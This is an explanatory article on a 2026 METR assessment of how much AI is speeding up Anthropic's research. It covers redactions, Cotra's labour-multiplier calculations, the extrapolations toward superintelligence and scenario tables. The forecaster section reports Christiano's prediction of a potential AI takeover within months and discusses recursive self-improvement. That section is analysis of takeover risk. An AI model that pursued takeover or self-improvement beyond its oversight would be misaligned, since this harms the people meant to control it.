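Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said this material could help other developers speed up. METR kept control of its conclusions and could say which of them depended on redacted evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

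Outsiders can refit the AECI scores, and some have, but they cannot reproduce the 80% attributed to AI because much of the reasoning behind it is redacted. That attribution is therefore the hardest of the main findings to check, although it matters most to the takeoff dispute. METR also dropped a planned check of how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, because Anthropic withdrew midway through.

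A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), compared Anthropic's public and confidential accounts. The public report in August put the speed-up from AI below 2x. The confidential version gave a central estimate just under 2x, and METR calculated 1.97x from one of the company's leading indicators. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

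A related threshold in Anthropic's policy requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Estimates from the AECI data range from 1.1 to 2.9, so the data do not show whether the true figure is above or below two.

### From a doubling of progress to ten times the labour

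Doubling overall progress may require AI to speed up researchers much more than twofold, perhaps tenfold, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, made this argument the day after the assessment's release.

Her calculation starts from effective compute. Training compute and software efficiency multiply, so their growth rates add. Let g_c be the old growth rate of training compute and g_s the old growth rate of software efficiency. If total growth doubles while g_c stays the same, software must grow faster by a factor of

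(2·(g_s + g_c) − g_c)/g_s = 2 + g_c/g_s

If software and training compute had contributed equally, this factor is 3. If software had contributed twice as much, it is 2.5. Cotra's range was 2.5 to 3, which she widened to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain. This step assumes that progress on AECI reflects growth in effective compute.

Next, she assumed that research labour (L) and computing power for experiments (E) matter equally, with an elasticity of substitution σ of 1, so that R = √(L·E). If experiment compute stays on its old trend, making research two to three times as productive takes four to nine times the labour, though other values of σ give different answers.

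| σ | Labour needed to double software progress | Labour needed to triple it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 times | 6.1 times |
| 1 (Cotra's assumption) | 4 times | 9 times |
| 0.8 | 4.6 times | 14 times |
| 0.5 | no amount is enough | no amount is enough |

If AI did more than double Anthropic's software progress without extra chips, the last row implies that σ cannot be as low as 0.5 in this formula. But METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute. If Anthropic also had twice as many chips for experiments as the old trend implied, the labour needed at σ = 1 would fall to between 2 and 4.5 times.

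In her last step, Cotra raised her estimate from between four and nine to about ten to account for good ideas becoming harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce keeps growing at about its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to hold progress at the new pace.

The size of this correction depends heavily on the inputs. Suppose that software efficiency used to triple every year and that r is 1. After six months at twice the old pace, efficiency is 1.7 times as high as it would have been on the old trend. Research effort must then also be 1.7 times as high to sustain that pace, which takes three times the labour at σ = 1, so the required speed-up rises from 4 to 12. At three times the old pace, the required speed-up rises from 9 to 81. Ten is a reasonable figure near the lower end of Cotra's assumptions, which also allow much larger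 ones.

Cotra used "ten times" to mean that each researcher gets ten days' work done in a day. This would achieve more than hiring ten times as many people.

She noted that the result matches informal polls at Anthropic, in which staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. The match is weak support, because employees voted with emoji reactions on Slack and METR treated the answers as very loose evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had criticised the company's use of a staff survey, citing its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. An employee who sets up an experiment 12 times as fast may also still have to wait just as long for the result.

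### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra expects further gains in AI to speed up researchers even more. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

If the pace of AI progress doubled after every year's worth of progress, infinitely many doublings could fit into 12 months. Here, a year's worth means the progress made in a year at the pace before October 2025. Starting at twice that pace, the first year's worth would take six months, the next three months, and the one after that six weeks. Compounding was weaker over the past year, when the pace doubled only once while Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress. If every further doubling also needs two years' worth, the steps would take 12 months, then six, then three, and the whole series would take two years.

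Both schedules no longer hold if each doubling of the pace needs more progress than the last. If each doubling needs exactly twice as much progress as the one before, they all take equally long. If it needs more than that, each doubling takes longer than the last and the acceleration fades. Possible causes include falling returns to research, a shortage of chips for experiments, and training runs that more labour cannot shorten.

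Money could also run short. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), which includes a refit of METR's graph, cites OpenAI data on its researchers' AI spending. By mid-August, a researcher at the 90th percentile was using about $7,500 worth of AI a day, roughly double the level five weeks earlier. Even if the real cost is a tenth of that, spending cannot keep doubling every five weeks for long. More efficient use might delay that limit by a few months.

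### How forecasters reacted

The assessment surprised some close observers of the field. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was less surprised because Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times about six weeks earlier.

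The forecasters behind AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI research soon automates itself, changed their forecasts the most. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) calculated that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. This is roughly 80% of a doubling if the causes multiply (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74), and it put reality five months ahead of their scenario. The member who expected the fastest progress had previously given even odds that AI would replace human researchers before 2029. Now all of them thought this would probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.

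In a November podcast with Dwarkesh Patel, Paul Christiano predicted very rapid progress and a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months, and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*). In lectures in Toronto the same month, he spoke of a high risk of takeover within three years.

This is compatible with Christiano's 2018 argument for a "slow" takeoff, though it may look like a reversal. He argued then that mediocre AI researchers would speed up progress before excellent ones existed, and such a gradual start does not limit how fast progress becomes later. METR describes AI that helps people a great deal but cannot yet do the most important work alone, which fits his prediction well.

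Mowshowitz agreed that forecast timelines should shorten but warned against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He put the chance that AI could take over AI research that year at not far below 50% and urged people to prepare for both outcomes.

### Other explanations for the acceleration

The most specific alternative explanation is a change in training methods. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's models had also begun to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained at large scale on problems with checkable answers. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so the doubling METR found may be the same one-time gain a year later.

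This explanation fits the pooled estimate. If OpenAI's acceleration was already part of the earlier trend, the industry as a whole would show a smaller change in October 2025, as METR found. It also fits METR's view that causes other than AI mattered in late 2025. It is harder to reconcile with the judgement that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but outsiders cannot examine the evidence behind that judgement. The explanations can overlap, since a new training method could start an acceleration that AI assistance then sustains.

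Alternatively, one unusually good family of models may have lifted the curve. dprkay found that a sudden jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, fits the graph well. Starting the faster growth ten weeks later, to give researchers time to make use of a new model, raises the figure to 1.69. dprkay guessed that the speed-up was about 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached two only recently. A pace that kept rising through the year would be better evidence of compounding than an abrupt doubling in October 2025, but the graph has too few models and too much error to distinguish these two patterns reliably.

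Other doubts concern what AECI measures. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) calls METR's central finding significant but notes that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers. Choosing which experiment to run is messier than running it. If AI improved twice as fast at graded tasks but no faster at research judgement, benchmarks would show the full acceleration, but recursive self-improvement would benefit much less.

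The effect of physical limits also remains uncertain, since the assessment barely covers what would happen if AI labour kept growing but the supply of chips did not. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, examined each link in the loop separately to see which ones the new evidence supports.

| Link in the loop | Davidson's change of view | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| More capable AI supplies more research labour | much stronger than he had thought | the evidence for AI's share is mostly redacted |
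| More labour produces more total research effort | slightly stronger | chips may limit the speed-up later |
| More research effort produces more capable AI | somewhat stronger | causes other than AI may explain part of the gain |

The acceleration is evidence against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps unless computing power grows faster. Davidson found it more plausible that a shortage of chips would cap progress at several times today's pace. Progress over the past year doesn't test this view because it has not come near the cap. Some training methods may also work only at larger scales, so researchers might find fewer of them if training compute stopped growing. Davidson concluded that the evidence makes an intelligence explosion more likely but that it "could still go either way".

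### Why one doubling fits both curves

AECI rises by about the same number of points each time effective compute doubles. A straight line on the index therefore means that effective compute is growing exponentially, which is p = 1 in the equation dI/dt = c·I^p. If a better training method or a fixed amount of AI help raises c once, the line becomes steeper but stays straight, whereas if p is above 1, it keeps getting steeper. Two straight lines joined in October 2025 can fit either case, because sudden and gradual changes in slope look much alike over a short period.

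A doubling could also be temporary. In the research equation, a one-time increase in labour speeds up progress at first, but the rate of progress then gradually falls back towards its old level.

dprkay reads the recent slope of METR's main fit as about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 before October 2025. From there, the next year could go in several directions.

| Pace from October 2026 | Points in the first six months | Points in the next six months | Total for the year |
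|---|---|---|---|
| Returns at once to the old trend | 7.6 | 7.6 | 15 |
| Stays at twice the old pace | 14.5 | 14.5 | 29 |
| Doubles again smoothly over the year | 17.3 | 24.5 | 42 |

After six months, a steady pace and a second doubling would differ by only about three points, which may be too little to detect. After a year, they would differ by 13. A gain of about 15 points over that year would suggest that the acceleration of 2026 had been temporary. A gain of 29 would fit a fast soft takeoff, in which a decade of progress at the earlier pace takes five years.

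A gain of 42 points would be much stronger evidence of compounding, especially if staff and chip numbers had not grown faster than before. It would also weaken the explanation that reasoning models caused the acceleration, since a company can adopt them for the first time only once. It would not prove that a hard takeoff had begun, because that would require the pace to keep doubling at ever shorter intervals, and a shortage of chips could still prevent a third doubling.

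Released models alone may not show which path Anthropic is on. Mowshowitz notes that the public models of 2026 are consistent with a single jump followed by growth at the old rate, and that only the scores of unreleased models made this interpretation hard to defend.
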